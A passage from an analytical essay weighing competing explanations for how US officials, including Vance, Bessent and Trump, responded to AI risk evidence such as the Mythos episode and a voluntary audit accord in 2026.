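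The April call is the best example of the first kind, and it counts against the attention view. But the men who made it had not been part of the 2023 turn, so it shows how officials respond to new evidence but little about whether an older belief had survived. Beyer and Lieu, who were both in Congress in 2023, are better examples for that question. They had little power over the retreat, though, so their steady views are only limited evidence about the people who carried it out.

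The turnover view fits events in Washington fairly well. On that view, officials who had never believed in the danger would do little unless new evidence persuaded them. Mythos seems to have persuaded Vance and Bessent that cyber-attacks were a serious risk, but Vance remained unpersuaded about loss of control. A defender of the correction view could say that officials revised their estimate of one risk and left the other unchanged, but Vance dismissed loss of control soon after an incident that should at least have made him explain why.

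Trump's choice of measures fits the competition view best. He cited China when he rejected new guardrails, then accepted audits and testing that would hardly slow anyone down. But that view also holds that officials still believed in the danger, and the word "hoax" suggests otherwise. The developers can claim some influence over the alarm in April but not over the rules. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September and got a voluntary accord.

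The duties created in 2026 are too new to provide the second kind of evidence. The accord's first deadline is 31 December, and the task force's 120 days end in February. If newspapers have lost interest by then, it will be more telling whether the companies hire their auditors on time and whether officials object if they don't.
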